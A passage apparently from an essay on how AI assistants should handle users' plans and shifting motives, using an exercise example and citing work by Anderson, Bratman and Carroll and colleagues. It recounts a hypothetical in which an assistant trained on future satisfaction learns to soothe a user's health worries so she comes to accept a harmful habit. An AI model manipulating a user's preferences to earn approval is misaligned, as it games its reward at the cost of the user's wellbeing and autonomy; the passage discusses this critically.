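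Anderson and colleagues also want developers to reward outcomes that appear only later, such as reduced regret and progress towards goals. They argue that tests confined to a single session miss harms that build up through many small nudges. The swaps are a simple case, since each looks like an improvement on the day. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that people deciding whether to abandon a plan should consider how they will see the decision afterwards. But later approval can mislead when the assistant has helped produce it. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of the story, the developers train Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with a habit that would have horrified her at the start. A lack of regret is therefore better evidence when the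 assistant has not tried to change how the user feels about the decision.

The assistant can choose when to discuss the exercise plan, so that the user stays free to change it but doesn't decide on whichever motive is strongest that morning. It can cancel today's session when asked and raise next week's in the evening, when neither answer spares the user any immediate effort. If the user then says they no longer want to exercise, the passage of time is a poor explanation for the change, and the assistant should drop the plan.
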